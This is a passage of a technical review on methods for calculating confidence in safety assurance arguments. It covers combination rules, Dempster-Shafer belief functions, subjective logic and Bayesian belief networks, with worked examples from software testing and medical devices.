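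### The penalty for a doubtful side-claim

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim, whatever rule they use to combine the subclaims. They can also multiply by a factor for the strength of the inference. In one of their examples, confidence of 0.8 in a single subclaim, confidence of 0.9 in the side-claim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference give 0.684.

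The side-claim is that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent. If assessors are only 90% confident of this, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take the drop as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the engineers would increase the calculated confidence by deleting the static analysis from their argument.

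This happens because multiplication gives no credit at all to scenarios in which the side-claim is false. Such caution makes sense for a side-claim like "the list of hazards is complete", since an unlisted hazard may have no safeguard. A failure of diversity does less damage, because the test results are still there. If testing supports the claim at 95% whether or not the methods are diverse, confidence is at least

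$$0.90 \times 0.995 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.9905 .$$

An assessor should therefore multiply confidences only when the argument would fail completely if the side-claim were false.

### Testing the weighted average

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when the subclaims divide the concerns into separate regions. In their example, a system faces two hazards. The assessors think that 60% of the risk comes from Hazard 1 alone, 30% from Hazard 2 alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Their confidence in the subclaims for these regions is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives

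$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.905 .$$

Multiplying by 99% confidence in the side-claim, that the regions are disjoint and complete, leaves 89.6%.

Now suppose the top claim is that every hazard is controlled. This implies the subclaim about "everything else", in which the assessors are only 80% confident. Nobody can consistently be more confident in a claim than in something it implies, so the average of 90.5% is impossible for this claim. By the Fréchet bounds, confidence in the top claim lies between 65% and 80%, and if the subclaims are independent it is 68.4%.

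The average is the right rule for a different kind of claim, such as "the system will deal safely with the next hazardous event". If exactly one of the three cases will arise, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then the probability that the system will handle it is 90.5%. This follows from the law of total probability, which does not require independence.

The chance that the system handles every event falls as events accumulate. Assume that the safeguard for each case either works every time or fails every time, and that the three safeguards are independent. The system then has a 90.5% chance of handling one event and about a 74% chance of handling ten in a row. In the long run the chance falls to 68.4%, the probability that all three safeguards work, because every case eventually arises.

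The rules also lead to different decisions about where to spend money. Raising confidence in the weakest subclaim from 80% to 90% adds only one percentage point to the average, because that subclaim covers a tenth of the risk. Raising confidence in the Hazard 1 subclaim from 90% to 95% adds three. Under the sum of doubts, which applies to the claim that every hazard is controlled, the first improvement adds ten points and the second adds five. A developer who wants to reduce expected harm should follow the average, provided the weights are right, but one who has promised that every hazard is controlled should not.

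Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the rule for decompositions by hazard, component and operating condition. It fits operating conditions best, because a system is usually in one condition at a time. When all the components have to work, the rule can hide a bad component among good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer this sort of objection by saying that the logical check comes first, and that assessors would never have accepted a very doubtful subclaim as true. That removes the worst cases, but a subclaim with 80% confidence evidently passes the check in their example.

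Here are the results for the original three subclaims, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% for the weighted average. (The printed formula in the report swaps the last two weights, which would give 0.86.)

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All subclaims needed; at most one can be false |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All needed; independent |
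| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All needed; later figures assume the earlier subclaims are true |
| Plain average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | One of three equally likely cases arises |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | One of three cases arises, with these weights |
| Maximum | largest of the three | 0.9 | Same conclusion; fully overlapping support |
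| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Same conclusion; independent support |

The results fall in this order because confidence that all the subclaims are true is at most the smallest of the three figures, any average lies between the smallest and the largest, and combining lines of support gives at least the largest. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby warned that the absolute values from their earlier method mean little and should be used only for comparison. But the values can't be meaningfully compared if one team averages confidence over its hazards and another multiplies.

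A real argument needs different rules at different steps. In the case for the infusion pump, testing at 95% and static analysis at 90% might both support the subclaim that the pump cannot deliver an overdose. The argument might also need two other premises, that the pump cannot push air into the vein (97%) and that the hazard list is complete (98%). If the two lines of support are independent, confidence in the overdose subclaim is 99.5%, and the three premises together give 94.5% by the sum of doubts or 94.6% by the product. Dependence between premises that are all needed has little effect when doubts are this small, but dependence between the lines of support matters much more. If they overlap fully, confidence in the overdose subclaim drops to 95% and the sum of doubts gives 90%, which nearly doubles the doubt about the top claim. Where the dependence is more complex, Bloomfield and Rushby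 recommend a Bayesian belief network for that step.

### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

All these rules use a single number for each claim, so they treat an absence of evidence like evidence against the claim. Belief functions distinguish the two. Arthur Dempster developed the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies but not for degrees of belief. He proposed that people could commit part of their belief to single hypotheses and part only to groups of hypotheses.

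For a claim that is either true or false, an assessor divides a total of 1 into a mass for "true", a mass for "false" and an uncommitted mass. Belief in the claim is the mass for "true". Plausibility is 1 minus the mass for "false", so it also includes the uncommitted mass. With masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, belief is 0.6 and plausibility is 0.9. The masses also distinguish between two situations that 50% confidence can describe. For the claim that a program has no faults, an untested program gets masses of 0, 0 and 1, while a program from a family in which half have faults gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

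Dempster's rule combines two sets of masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, from independent bodies of evidence. Multiply each mass in one set by each mass in the other, and give the product to whatever the two hypotheses have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. Discard the conflict and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 1:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

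For example, the claim might be that some software has no unreachable code. Testing gives masses of 0.7 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.2 uncommitted, and static analysis gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Analysis: true (0.6) | Analysis: false (0.1) | Analysis: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing: true (0.7)** | true, 0.42 | conflict, 0.07 | true, 0.21 |
| **Testing: false (0.1)** | conflict, 0.06 | false, 0.01 | false, 0.03 |
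| **Testing: uncommitted (0.2)** | true, 0.12 | false, 0.02 | uncommitted, 0.06 |

The products for "true" add up to 0.75, those for "false" add up to 0.06, 0.06 stays uncommitted, and the remaining 0.13 is conflict. Dividing the first three values by 0.87, their total without the conflict, gives masses of 0.86 for "true", 0.07 for "false" and 0.07 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is therefore 0.86, and its plausibility is 0.93.

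If neither body of evidence puts any mass on "false", there is no conflict, and the uncommitted masses multiply. Uncommitted masses of 0.05 and 0.10 give 0.005, so belief is 0.995. This is the product of doubts again. Shafer traces it to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who worked out how far to trust two witnesses to the same event. The event remains unproved only if neither witness is reliable. On this reading, 95% is the chance that the testing is reliable, and the other 5% is the chance that it is unreliable and so provides no evidence either way.

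Combining two lines of support can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether the remainder in each is uncommitted or is disbelief. In the earlier example with two lines at 49%, if the remaining 51% is uncommitted in each case, Dempster's rule gives 74%, the same as the product of doubts. If the remaining 51% is disbelief, each line counts slightly against the claim, and the rule gives 48%. The 49% figure alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two calculations.

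### Zadeh's patient

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule. Two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of a brain tumour and gives meningitis 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives meningitis 1%. The rule multiplies the doctors' beliefs for each pair of diagnoses. They agree only on meningitis, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and rescales what is left, so belief in meningitis becomes 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

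The result depends entirely on the first doctor giving concussion no chance and the second giving a tumour no chance. Dubois and Prade (1985) showed in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* that under Dempster's rule, a zero and a very small value may lead to very different results. If each doctor moves one percentage point from their favoured diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, belief in meningitis drops from 100% to about 0.5%.

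One defence is that the example misdescribes the doctors. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a remodelled version that draws on a reply by Haenni. In this version, the disease that both doctors doubted ends with a probability of about 1%, and the two favoured diagnoses have about 49.5% each. Haenni also suggested discounting the doctors, which means moving part of each one's mass to "uncommitted" because the doctor may be wrong. *DSmT*, a paper that favours a rival theory, objects that Haenni discounted each doctor by 20% without saying where that figure came from, and that two sources can conflict without being unreliable.

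The complaint about the 20% discount is fair, but the exact figure matters little. Belief in meningitis is 0.9% with a 20% discount and 1.5% with a 1% discount. It matters more that neither doctor is treated as infallible. Zadeh's doctors can both be right to exclude the other's diagnosis only if the patient has meningitis.

Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) offer a bolder defence, which is to accept the 100%. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, they argue that Dempster's rule extends Bayes' theorem and agrees with it whenever there is no ignorance, provided the prior is treated as the first piece of evidence and the likelihoods, rescaled to add up to 1, as the next. If we treat the first doctor's figures as the prior and the second's as likelihoods, Bayes' theorem also makes meningitis certain. No evidence can raise a prior of zero. Anyone who rejects Dempster's rule because of Zadeh's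 patient should therefore be equally worried about careless zeros in a Bayesian analysis.

Another criticism, from Tchamova and Dezert's *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012), is that one source can have "dictatorial power" over the result. For example, if one doctor puts 90% on a tumour and 10% on "tumour or meningitis", and another puts 90% on concussion and leaves 10% uncommitted, the combined masses are exactly those of the first doctor. Here too the cause is a hidden zero, because the first doctor's masses rule out concussion. The defence by Xu and colleagues probably covers this case as well, but it doesn't make the rule safe for assessors who write "0" when they mean "I doubt it".

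### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic also uses belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. It adds a base rate $a$, the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. Together the four numbers form an opinion, and the probability it implies is $b + au$. An assessor with $r$ observations for a claim and $s$ against it can calculate an opinion directly:

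$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

$W$ controls how fast uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2. With a base rate of 0.5, eight successes and no failures give $b = 0.8$, $d = 0$ and $u = 0.2$, which implies a probability of 0.9. With 899 successes and 99 failures, the probability is also 0.9, but uncertainty is only 0.002. A flat prior would give the same probabilities, so they share its weaknesses, but the opinion also shows how much evidence there is.

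One of subjective logic's rules for combining opinions, "cumulative fusion", adds the observations behind two independent opinions about the same claim. Two batches of eight successes become one batch of 16, and belief rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Dempster's rule would combine the same two opinions into a belief of 0.96, because it treats each batch as independent evidence that could settle the claim alone. For repeated tests of one kind, adding the counts seems more sensible.

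*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns a rule for combining confidence to every link in an assurance argument. Opinions about subclaims are multiplied when the claim needs all of them, and combined by the rule for "or" when the subclaims are alternatives. Opinions from independent evidence for the same claim are fused. Assessors also give two opinions about the conclusion of each inference, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming it is false.

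They try this on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. For every inference they set belief in the conclusion at 0.95 and uncertainty at 0.05 if the premise is true, and disbelief at 1 if it is false. The results for the top claim are:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Complete belief in all three pieces | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

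One subclaim in the argument has no evidence in any of the three runs. This does not reduce confidence in the claim above it, because the subclaim is only an extra line of support and fusing an opinion with total ignorance leaves the opinion unchanged. Even perfect evidence yields a belief of only 0.86, since each inference on the way up adds some uncertainty. An argument with more levels would lose more belief, much as with the old product rule.

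Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for fusion and for logical combination assume independent evidence, and that this assumption is often false, for example when several metrics rely on one dataset. Subjective logic has an averaging rule for dependent evidence, but assessors still have to recognise the dependence. They also have to supply more opinions as the argument grows. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the approach to systems already in operation.

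### Why Bloomfield and Rushby reject both

Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief functions and subjective logic unsuitable for Assurance 2.0. Their main objection is that these methods use one calculation to assess whether the logic is sound, whether anybody has answered the critics, and how strong the argument is. Assurance 2.0 assesses these separately, so no disbelief should be left by the time the calculation starts. They accept that theories of evidence are plausible for the step from evidence to a claim, where they use confirmation measures. Above that step the argument consists of logical reasoning, which they think these theories represent badly. They also cite the criticisms of Dempster's rule and take the many rival rules as a sign that its users haven't settled the details.

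The last point is the weakest. Xu and colleagues answer that, as far as they know, the rival rules invented in response to Zadeh aren't probabilistic, so their number doesn't count against Dempster's rule. Bloomfield and Rushby also have several rules, and they are right to, because subclaims can support a claim in several ways.

Their main objection is convincing about disbelief but less so about ignorance. If somebody has a serious counterargument, the assessors should stop and deal with it rather than just lower their belief from 0.9 to 0.8. But even after they have resolved every defeater, one team's 90% may come from eight tests and another's from nearly a thousand, and the single probability passed up the argument does not show the difference.

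Assessors can keep some of that information without adopting a new theory by giving each subclaim a lower and an upper probability and applying the Fréchet bounds to both. If the probabilities of three subclaims lie between 0.85 and 0.95, 0.75 and 0.95, and 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that all three are true is between 0.30 and 0.90. If the assessors can also show that the subclaims are independent, the range narrows to 0.45–0.81.

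## Bayesian belief networks: modelling premises that depend on one another

If confidence in three premises is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and nobody knows how they depend on one another, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. Assessors who know something about the dependence can narrow this range with a Bayesian belief network, a graph of uncertain variables in which arrows show direct dependence and tables give conditional probabilities. But they have to supply many more numbers, and a mistake in one of them can be hard to spot.

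### What an argument diagram leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the method with software testing. In their argument diagram, the claim that some software is correct rests on three premises: the specification is correct (99% confidence), the test oracle is correct (92%), and the software has passed its tests (97%). They average the three figures to get 96%.

Averaging is a doubtful rule here because the argument needs all three premises, but a different rule wouldn't solve the main problem. Programmers write the software and testers derive the oracle from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong as a result, and the tests may miss the fault. The diagram shows that each premise supports the claim, but neither the diagram nor the three percentages show that a single mistake could undermine two of the premises.

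The arrows in a belief network also mean something different from the lines in an argument. In the argument, the test results support the claim that the software is correct. In the network, an arrow leads from the software's correctness to the test results, because correct software is more likely to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no automatic way to turn an argument into a network, and that drawing the network takes "a creative act".

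### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each uncertain variable is a node. If an arrow leads from one node to another, the first is called a parent of the second. Every node has a table with the probabilities of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Bloomfield and Rushby's network has five nodes with two values each:

| Node | Parents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$: specification is correct | none | 99% |
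| $A$: testability is high | $Z$ | 95% if the specification is correct, 20% if not |
| $S$: system is correct | $Z$ | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| $O$: oracle is correct | $Z$, $A$ | Correct specification: 99% with high testability, 70% with low. Incorrect specification: 2% with high, 1% with low |
| $T$: tests pass | $S$, $O$ | Correct system: 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one. Incorrect system: 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

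Testability is the likelihood that tests derived from the specification will reveal whether it is correct. The numbers are for illustration only, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as "plucked from the air".

The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(Z,A,S,O,T) = P(Z)\,P(A \mid Z)\,P(S \mid Z)\,P(O \mid Z,A)\,P(T \mid S,O).$$

For example, the chance that everything is in order and the tests pass is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1, or about 92%.

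Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. There is no arrow between the system and the oracle, so once assessors know whether the specification is correct, learning about the oracle should not change their confidence in the system. Until then it should, because a bad oracle is evidence of a bad specification, and therefore of a bad system. Such assumptions also reduce the number of probabilities needed. Five two-valued variables have 32 combinations of values, which would take 31 separate probabilities to describe without them, but the tables above contain only 13.

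When assessors learn the value of a node, they drop every combination that contradicts it and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This applies Bayes' theorem to the whole network and updates beliefs in both directions along the arrows. With the tables above, for instance, learning that the tests passed lowers the chance of an incorrect specification from 1% to 0.4%.

### A hidden error in the testing network

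Bloomfield and Rushby ran their network in Hugin, a commercial program, and report that a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time. They call the second figure disappointing and attribute it to the oracle. If they require high testability before testing begins, the figure for an incorrect system falls to 13.33%. They suggest that similar reasoning may explain some objectives in DO-178C, the current guideline for aircraft software, which asks developers to ensure that each low-level requirement can be verified.

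But the 33.07% can't be right if the printed tables are correct. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so the average can't exceed 30% for any mix of the two.

Anyone can work out the right figure by imagining 100,000 projects. In 99,000 of them the specification is correct, and 1% of these, or 990, still produce an incorrect system. In the other 1,000 the specification is incorrect, and half of these produce an incorrect system. Averaged over high and low testability, the oracle is correct in 97.55% of projects with a correct specification and in 1.2% of the others. The 1,490 incorrect systems therefore divide as follows:

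| Specification | Oracle | Incorrect systems | Chance of passing | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 965.7 | 5% | 48.3 |
| Correct | Bad | 24.3 | 30% | 7.3 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 6.0 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect | Bad | 494.0 | 30% | 148.2 |

About 204 of the 1,490 incorrect systems (13.7%) pass. Most of these come from projects with an incorrect specification and a bad oracle. The oracle is bad in 3.4% of all projects but in 35% of those with an incorrect system. An assessor who treated the oracle and the system as independent would estimate a 5.9% chance that an incorrect system passes, less than half the true figure.

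The same calculation with high testability gives 7.6%. Changing only the 30% entry to about 86% reproduces both reported figures exactly. This is only a guess, but somebody may have typed 30 and 5 into a column that should have added up to 100, and the program may have rescaled them, turning the 30 into 30/35, or 85.7%. The reported figures come from the December 2025 report. Bloomfield and Rushby released a revised version in March 2026, and anyone using the example should check the figures there.

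| | Reported | Recalculated | Reported, high testability | Recalculated, high testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.7% | 13.33% | 7.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Confidence in the system after a pass | 99.49% | 99.79% | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| Confidence in the system after a failure | 59.21% | 53.0% | 36.33% | 34.9% |

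(The likelihood ratios follow from the first two rows.)

Confidence after a pass barely changes, because the assessors were already 98.5% confident in the system before the tests. Someone who looked only at that row would have no reason to suspect an error. The likelihood ratio more than doubles, so the tests are much better evidence than the reported figures indicate. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice still holds, since high testability almost halves the number of incorrect systems that pass. The error here also understated the tests' value, which is safer than overstating it.

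The mistake is instructive because it is not visible in the diagram or the printed tables, and the program displays its results to four digits. Two simple checks would have caught it. One is to confirm that each result lies between the smallest and largest table entries that contribute to it, and the other is to calculate at least one result by hand.

### When a second line of argument doesn't help

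Some safety standards recommend supporting a claim with two different arguments, or "legs". For example, a British defence standard from 1997 suggested combining a logical proof that the software is correct with statistical testing. The idea comes from engineering, where a system that works as long as either of two components works is at least as reliable as the better component. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a belief network to examine whether the same is true of arguments.

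Littlewood and Wright consider the claim that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The testing leg consists of thousands of tests without a failure, and the verification leg is a proof that the system meets its specification. The specification affects both the system and the oracle, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's later network. It also affects the verification, because a proof against an incorrect specification is weak evidence for the claim. Littlewood and Wright are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that a bad oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against an incorrect specification.

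In one of their examples, the specification has an 80% chance of being correct, and verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake. Suppose the oracle also has an 80% chance of being correct. The doubt left after 4,602 clean tests and a successful proof is 0.022% if the specification and the oracle are never wrong together, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if they are always wrong together. An assessor who knew only the two 80% figures couldn't tell which result applied.

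Other beliefs about the system, specification and oracle give less extreme results:

| Effect of using both legs | Confidence from verification alone | From testing alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Small gain | 88% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Testing adds almost nothing to verification | 67.02% | 70.76% | 67.03% |
| Verification cancels most of the gain from testing | 96.59% | 99.96% | 96.71% |

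Even the large gain is smaller than independence would suggest. Multiplying the two doubts of 12% would leave 1.4%, but the network leaves 4.5%.

In the last row, adding verification to the tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.71%, even though verification alone raises it from 80% to 96.59%. The assessor in this example is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the software is perfect. A proof would therefore succeed less than 1% of the time if the specification were correct, since nearly all imperfect software would fail it, but would always succeed if the specification were incorrect. When the proof does succeed, the probability that the specification is incorrect rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. An incorrect specification very probably means that the test oracle is bad too, in which case the clean tests provide no evidence.

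A test run with no failures can also lower confidence. In another example, the assessor starts out 99.6% confident in the claim but expects even a good system to fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. The tests produce no failures. A correct oracle would report no failures less than 1% of the time, while a bad one would always do so, so the chance that the oracle is bad rises from 0.6% to 47%. Since the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, the assessor also has to doubt the specification, and confidence in the claim drops to 66.8%.

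Littlewood and Wright found such cases by using a computer to search through possible beliefs, and they concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic. Their pessimistic assumptions probably also make the effect stronger. They say their results show what might happen and leave open whether it happens when real experts assess real systems.

Testing can't backfire in this way if the claim is that the system never fails. In their model a perfect system always passes the tests, so

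$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{pass})} \ge P(\text{perfect}).$$

This is a point in favour of stating the claim as an absence of faults, as conservative Bayesian inference does.

Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for the doubt, with 12 adjustable parameters, rather than relying only on running the network with particular numbers. The results still surprised them. They think someone who just filled in the tables and read off the answer would probably never have noticed these effects, and they take this as a warning against trusting a purely numerical analysis. They also found no standard way to build the two-legged network from two single-legged ones, because somebody has to add the doubts that the legs share.

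### Networks derived from the argument

Drawing a network from scratch is a lot of work, so several researchers have proposed taking its structure from the argument. Five of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed are based on belief networks. Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, apply their method to an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA. The claim they assess is that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The evidence includes wind-tunnel data on the air-pressure probe, the design team's review of the formula, and a proof that the code implements the formula.

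Every node in their network is a level of confidence, from "very low" (0 to 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 to 1). For a piece of evidence, the analyst gives a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, with its centre at the analyst's confidence. For a claim with two parents, whose confidence levels are $C_1$ and $C_2$, the centre and variance of the curve are

$$\mu = \frac{w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2}{w_1 + w_2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{w_1 + w_2},$$

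where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ express how important each parent is. Denney and colleagues give the proof and the specification weights of 100 each, so the variance is 0.005.

With equal weights, confidence of 0.1 in the proof and 0.9 in the specification gives a centre of 0.5, or "medium" confidence that the computation is correct. That is too generous if the claim needs both. The size of the weights also matters, which analysts may not expect. Weights of 1 and 1 describe the same relative importance as 100 and 100, but they give a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.005, which makes the curve almost flat.

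The method also puts different kinds of confidence on one scale. A 90% statistical confidence level from a calibration experiment enters the network as 0.9, and so does a developer's 90% subjective confidence in the proof. Denney and colleagues acknowledge that the weights, conditional probabilities and independence assumptions still need to be justified, and that dependence between argument legs is a problem for larger cases.

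Hobbs and Lloyd (2012), in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, keep true-or-false claims but replace the full tables with formulas called noisy-OR and noisy-AND. Diemert and Weber (2026) explain in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that, for each argument step, the analyst chooses one of the two formulas, gives every subclaim a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and sets a "leakage" $k$ for whatever the subclaims don't explain.

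**Noisy-OR** is for subclaims that each support the claim separately. In its standard form,

$$P(\text{claim}) = 1 - (1-k)\prod_{i\ \text{true}} (1-w_i),$$

where the product covers only the subclaims that are true, and $k$ is the probability of the claim if none of them is. Suppose that testing has a weight of 0.9, static analysis has a weight of 0.8, and the leakage is 0.1. The claim then has a probability of 10% with neither, 91% with testing alone, 82% with static analysis alone and 98.2% with both.

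**Noisy-AND** is for subclaims that the claim needs:

$$P(\text{claim}) = (1-k)\prod_{i\ \text{false}} (1-w_i).$$

Here $k$ is the probability that the claim is false even though every subclaim is true. A weight of 1 means that the claim cannot be true without the subclaim. With a lower weight, a false subclaim reduces confidence in the claim but does not rule it out. Suppose an infusion pump's hazard list may be incomplete, but an unlisted hazard could well be harmless. With $k = 0.01$ and a weight of 0.4 for the hazard list, an incomplete list lowers confidence that the pump is safe from 99% to 59%. Simple multiplication would leave out the possibility that the unlisted hazard is harmless.

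These formulas apply when the truth of each subclaim is known. If the subclaims are independent and have probabilities $p_i$, averaging over all the cases gives

$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-k)\prod_i (1-w_i p_i), \qquad P_{\text{AND}} = (1-k)\prod_i \big(1-w_i(1-p_i)\big).$$

With no leakage and all weights equal to 1, the noisy gates reduce to the product of doubts and the product rule from the previous section. So without further arrows, a network of noisy gates mostly repeats those rules with extra adjustments. The analyst still has to add a common parent to represent an incorrect specification that causes errors in both the software and the oracle.

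The formulas also assume that each subclaim acts separately. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table, a bad oracle makes a correct system less likely to pass (50% instead of 100%) but an incorrect system more likely to pass (30% instead of 5%). Noisy-AND can match the 100%, 50% and 5% figures, with weights of 0.5 for the oracle and 0.95 for the system, but it then gives an incorrect system with a bad oracle a 2.5% chance of passing instead of 30%. It would therefore understate the chance of a false pass in the case that worries assessors most.

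### How many numbers a network needs

Noisy gates are attractive because they need few numbers. If a node and its $n$ parents have two values each, the full table needs $2^n$ probabilities, while a noisy gate needs $n$ weights and a leakage. If they have $m$ values each, the full table needs $(m-1)\,m^n$ probabilities.

| Parents | Full table, two values | Noisy gate | Full table, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
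| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 500 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 39 million |

Denney and colleagues avoid the last column by calculating their tables from weights. Analysts can also insert intermediate nodes, so that no node has many parents.

Diemert and Weber estimate the work of applying Hobbs and Lloyd's method to a whole assurance case. Six published arguments had 370 nodes on average. An argument of about that size would require up to 971 decisions, or about 480 if a tool supplied sensible defaults for most steps. Diemert and Weber estimate that those 480 decisions would take 14 hours. About 11 of those hours come from their assumption that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes, which seems optimistic for a long test report. The estimate also leaves out the work of finding shared doubts, because they model the argument as a tree, in which no two branches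 share a premise.

The defaults can also leave a claim with too much confidence. Diemert and Weber suppose a tool would divide the weight equally among the subclaims, so each of two would get 0.5. Under noisy-AND with no leakage, a claim would then keep 50% confidence if one of two necessary premises were false, and 25% if both were. Analysts would have to notice steps with necessary premises and change the weights by hand.

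### What guessed inputs can still show

Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, warns that rough inputs like "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce an output of 78.73662772635%. But he values networks for sensitivity analysis, because changing one input at a time can show which guesses affect the result, even when nobody can defend the exact numbers.

In the testing network, using the printed tables, the doubt about the system after it passes its tests is 0.21%. Doubling the chance of each possible problem gives:

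| Problem | Change in the input | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A bad oracle lets an incorrect system pass | 30% to 60% | 0.37% |
| The specification is incorrect | 1% to 2% | 0.36% |
| The system is incorrect despite a correct specification | 1% to 2% | 0.27% |
| A correct oracle lets an incorrect system pass | 5% to 10% | 0.26% |
| Testability is low despite a correct specification | 5% to 10% | 0.22% |

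The input at the top seems to be the one that was wrong in the reported calculation, so a sensitivity analysis would have shown the analysts which input to check first. Doubling each input is a crude test, though, because the assessors may be far less sure of some inputs than others. It is better to vary each input across the range they find plausible.

Analysts can also work backwards to find how low an input can go before the decision changes. If a regulator wants 99% confidence in the system after it passes its tests, the specification needs about a 94% chance of being correct, with the other inputs unchanged. Two assessors who put this chance at 96% and 99% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates meet the requirement. If one of them puts it at 90%, they should review the specification before running more tests.

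Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom only one spoke well of quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities needed.

But varying the numbers can't reveal a missing node or arrow. BlackBerry QNX had built the belief networks for its early cases mainly to convince its own safety engineers, because the auditors were content with argument diagrams. When it used eliminative argumentation instead for its 2018 case, it found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some may have come to light simply because people were looking at the product again, but Hobbs gives much of the credit to a change in the questions. For example, programmers had to publish the results of a static analysis with every code change they submitted for review. They had always said yes when asked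 whether they followed this rule. But when they were asked whether they could think of an occasion when somebody hadn't, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising the code during a review, which had bothered them for some time.

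## Have the methods been shown to work?

Most people who propose a way to calculate confidence support it with one worked example whose answer looks sensible. Graydon and Holloway asked whether the answers stay sensible when the example changes. This matters because most of the methods they reviewed are meant to help people decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

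Graydon and Holloway looked for proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments through web and database searches, alerts for new papers, and reference lists, and found twelve methods in fifteen papers. Five methods use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses a weighted average. For ten of the twelve, the papers contain no empirical test of whether the results can be trusted.

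For each method, the two reviewers first tried to reproduce the published example, which was often difficult. They had to borrow Cyra and Górski's software because the papers left out some of the functions needed. They found the weights for Denney and colleagues' network by trial and error. Duan and colleagues confirmed, when asked, that one parameter printed as 2 in their paper should have been 3. The reviewers then varied each example and looked for implausible results. Where possible, they kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method.

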